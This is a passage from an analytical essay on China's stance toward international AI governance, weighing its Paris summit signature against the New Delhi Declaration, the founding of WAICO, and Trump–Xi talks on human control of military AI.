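No prominent politician or researcher seems to have based this argument on the Paris summit. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came fairly close in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, he says that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. But in the same interview he described an agreement with China on military AI, so he evidently did not think that China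 refuses all rules.

Correcting the misconception removes one example used to support the argument but does not refute it. Its supporters can still cite texts that China did not join, such as those from Seoul in 2024.

Even if China had refused to sign in Paris, that would have been weak evidence that it opposes international AI rules, because a government can want such rules and still turn down one text over its wording. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration but later signed the 2026 REAIM declaration and the Paris Call of 2026.

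The conclusion about restraint also doesn't hold for every kind of restraint. A country that tests its own models for dangerous abilities reduces the risk from those models whatever Chinese developers do. The argument is stronger for measures that only work if all the leading countries take part, such as a pause in development. Those measures depend on China keeping to an agreement, and its signature on a statement that required nothing of its signatories can't show whether it would.

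### The claim that China was the cooperative power

Chinese state media made the opposite argument within three days of the summit. In the China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all*, Cao (2025) wrote that the United States was absent from a "collective pledge" and cited analysts who thought its absence made Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. As further evidence of China's good intentions, he mentioned the Chinese-led UN resolution of July 2024 on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries supported, and DeepSeek's cheap open-source model.

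Cao correctly reported that China had signed and the United States had not. However, he did not mention that Britain had also not signed, and this omission makes the contrast between the two powers look neater than it was. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance, so it is hard to class as either cooperative or obstructive.

The argument is better supported on the United States than on China. The United States did refuse to sign, reportedly in part over multilateralism. China made no visible concession by signing a non-binding text that partly matched its existing policy. Fifty-seven other states signed on the same terms, and few people would treat each of those signatures as proof of a commitment to AI governance.

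The Paris signature still shows that China, though absent from the Seoul texts, had not decided to stay out of the AI summit series. China also accepted the language on human rights, which it could have used as a reason to decline.

### The New Delhi Declaration

A year after Paris, China, Britain and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, issued at the close of the fourth summit in the series in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it. By 12 March, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, put the number at 91 and listed China and all the G7 countries, which include Britain and the United States, among the endorsers.

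The declaration is non-binding and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, for example through wider access and more use in health care and education. Nolan found little operational detail in it and pointed out that it avoids the fact that a few countries and companies control most of the computing power and expertise needed to build advanced models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told her that people in the corridors had urgently discussed risks such as loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

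At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". He also called American AI the "gold standard", as Vance had done in Paris. The administration's position had apparently changed little in a year, yet it refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi.

Differences between the two texts may explain some of this. The Brookings commentators note that the New Delhi Declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and they think the American endorsement might show some openness to such cooperation. But Nolan describes the declaration's principles as "inclusive", reportedly one of the words the Trump administration objected to in Paris, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The host may also have mattered, because India joined the American-led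 Pax Silica group on the sidelines of the summit and the United States had little reason to embarrass it that week.

The United States signed a similar text while completely rejecting global governance, so China's signature cannot show that China accepts it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since helped set up an international AI organization, a more substantial step than signing a statement. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), Xi then promoted it at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

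*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the organization's founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom joined. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organization had 38 members by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

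According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the members' broad stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance and to make sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement from a telecoms body of former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim.

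Each WAICO member has one vote on the organisation's council, according to Sytnik (2026) in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The council is supposed to decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The agreement also limits WAICO to civil uses of AI, as the footnote limited the Paris statement.

Supporters present WAICO as a way to give poorer countries more say. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the proposal reflects the wishes of the Global South and would help close the gap in access to AI. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist from Karachi, wrote in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that one-sided governance was giving way to something "more representative". Wu's *World AI Conference* (2026), a report for the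 state broadcaster CGTN, reported that foreign participants at the conference in Shanghai welcomed the organisation.

All of this praise appeared in Chinese state media, but the demand for help with AI is real. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva earlier the same month, the organisers asked governments and other groups for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China offers capacity-building directly. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

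Critics doubt that equal votes will mean equal influence. Sytnik writes that most states discuss the rules while a minority controls the models, computing power and data, and asks whether WAICO will mainly extend China's influence. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees WAICO as part of a race between China and the United States to set global AI norms, which reminds him of the Cold War. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, also links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards.

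WAICO sits outside the United Nations system, which is another difficulty because China supported a text in Paris that gave the UN a central place in AI governance. Tanner and colleagues describe WAICO as part of an "alternative institutional structure". But WAICO and the UN are not necessarily rivals. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the WAICO signing, and its members have promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

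It is also unclear how much WAICO will require of its members. A scholar writing on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog proposed giving it authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The summaries of the agreement by Xinhua and China Daily mention no such power. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project on standards in China, describes WAICO's leadership and governance as still unsettled.

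WAICO is better evidence than the Paris signature against the claim that China rejects international AI governance. Founding an organisation takes sustained diplomatic work, which a government that wanted no international discussion of AI would be unlikely to do. But China may favour WAICO because it expects to shape the organisation, so WAICO is weaker evidence that China would accept rules written by others.

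Meanwhile, the United States has been building its own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners joined Pax Silica at its June 2026 summit, bringing it to 24 signatories. They also report that 35 countries, including the United States, signed a joint statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In August, Stanciuc reported that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Kazakhstan already belonged to both, having joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

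### Trump and Xi in November 2026

The leaders of both countries discussed AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

He then said he opposed regulation, but reports differ on what kind. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS and based on White House pool notes, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu, has "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposition to "robust" regulation would cover American domestic law as well as international rules. "Globalist" seems more likely, since it fits what Kratsios said in New Delhi, and Euronews'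 *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also says he was opposing global rules.

Xi told the same gathering that AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth", and announced $20 million for cooperation within APEC. Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to keep technology development open. So his message, much like China's in Paris, was mostly about growth and access.

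Xi said more about safety in his meeting with Trump that day. According to Xinhua's account, republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump asked for more cooperation on several subjects, including super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

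The two governments may mean different things by "human control." *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, interprets it in the Chinese context as control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Someone could share Xi's worry about AI systems acting on their own and still object to control by such bodies.

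The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement, although Xi's words about human control are consistent with one.

At a September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

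These talks do not fit either claim about Paris very well. China has discussed limits on military AI with the United States, its main rival, which it would be unlikely to do if it rejected all rules. The United States joined these talks while publicly opposing global regulation, so it seems to object more to worldwide rules and institutions than to agreements with China.

### Evidence that reveals more than a signature

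Domestic law is a better guide to China's position than a summit statement because companies have to follow it and officials have to enforce it. China has had binding rules on generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. China Economic Review reported that in July 2026 Xi promised to improve the country's AI laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". By comparison, the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, but Tanner and colleagues stress that this is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

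China therefore seems more willing than the United States to put legal limits on its own developers. But its rules also control political content, and stopping a chatbot from criticising the government does not reduce the safety risks discussed at the Bletchley summit. Laws that forced Chinese companies to delay or withdraw a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence of concern about safety.

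China's conduct in UN bodies is also informative, especially when it has to take a position on a specific proposal. Besides abstaining on autonomous weapons in 2025, it submitted a position paper in July 2026 to the first meeting of a new UN forum on digital security. Stanciuc quotes China's central demand, that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in developing technology. This principle is easy to reconcile with a non-binding statement like the one from Paris, but it would be much harder to reconcile with international inspections or binding limits on what a country's developers may build.

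Accepting verification would be the most convincing evidence, because it means letting outsiders see what a government would prefer to keep secret. There seems to be no public example of China accepting outside checks on its AI. The closest candidate is the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Checking compliance properly might require access to military command systems, which neither government is likely to allow.

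The channel for AI incidents could provide an easier test. If a Chinese model caused a serious accident and Beijing promptly reported it to Washington through the channel, that would reveal more about Beijing's willingness to cooperate than China's signature in Paris did.
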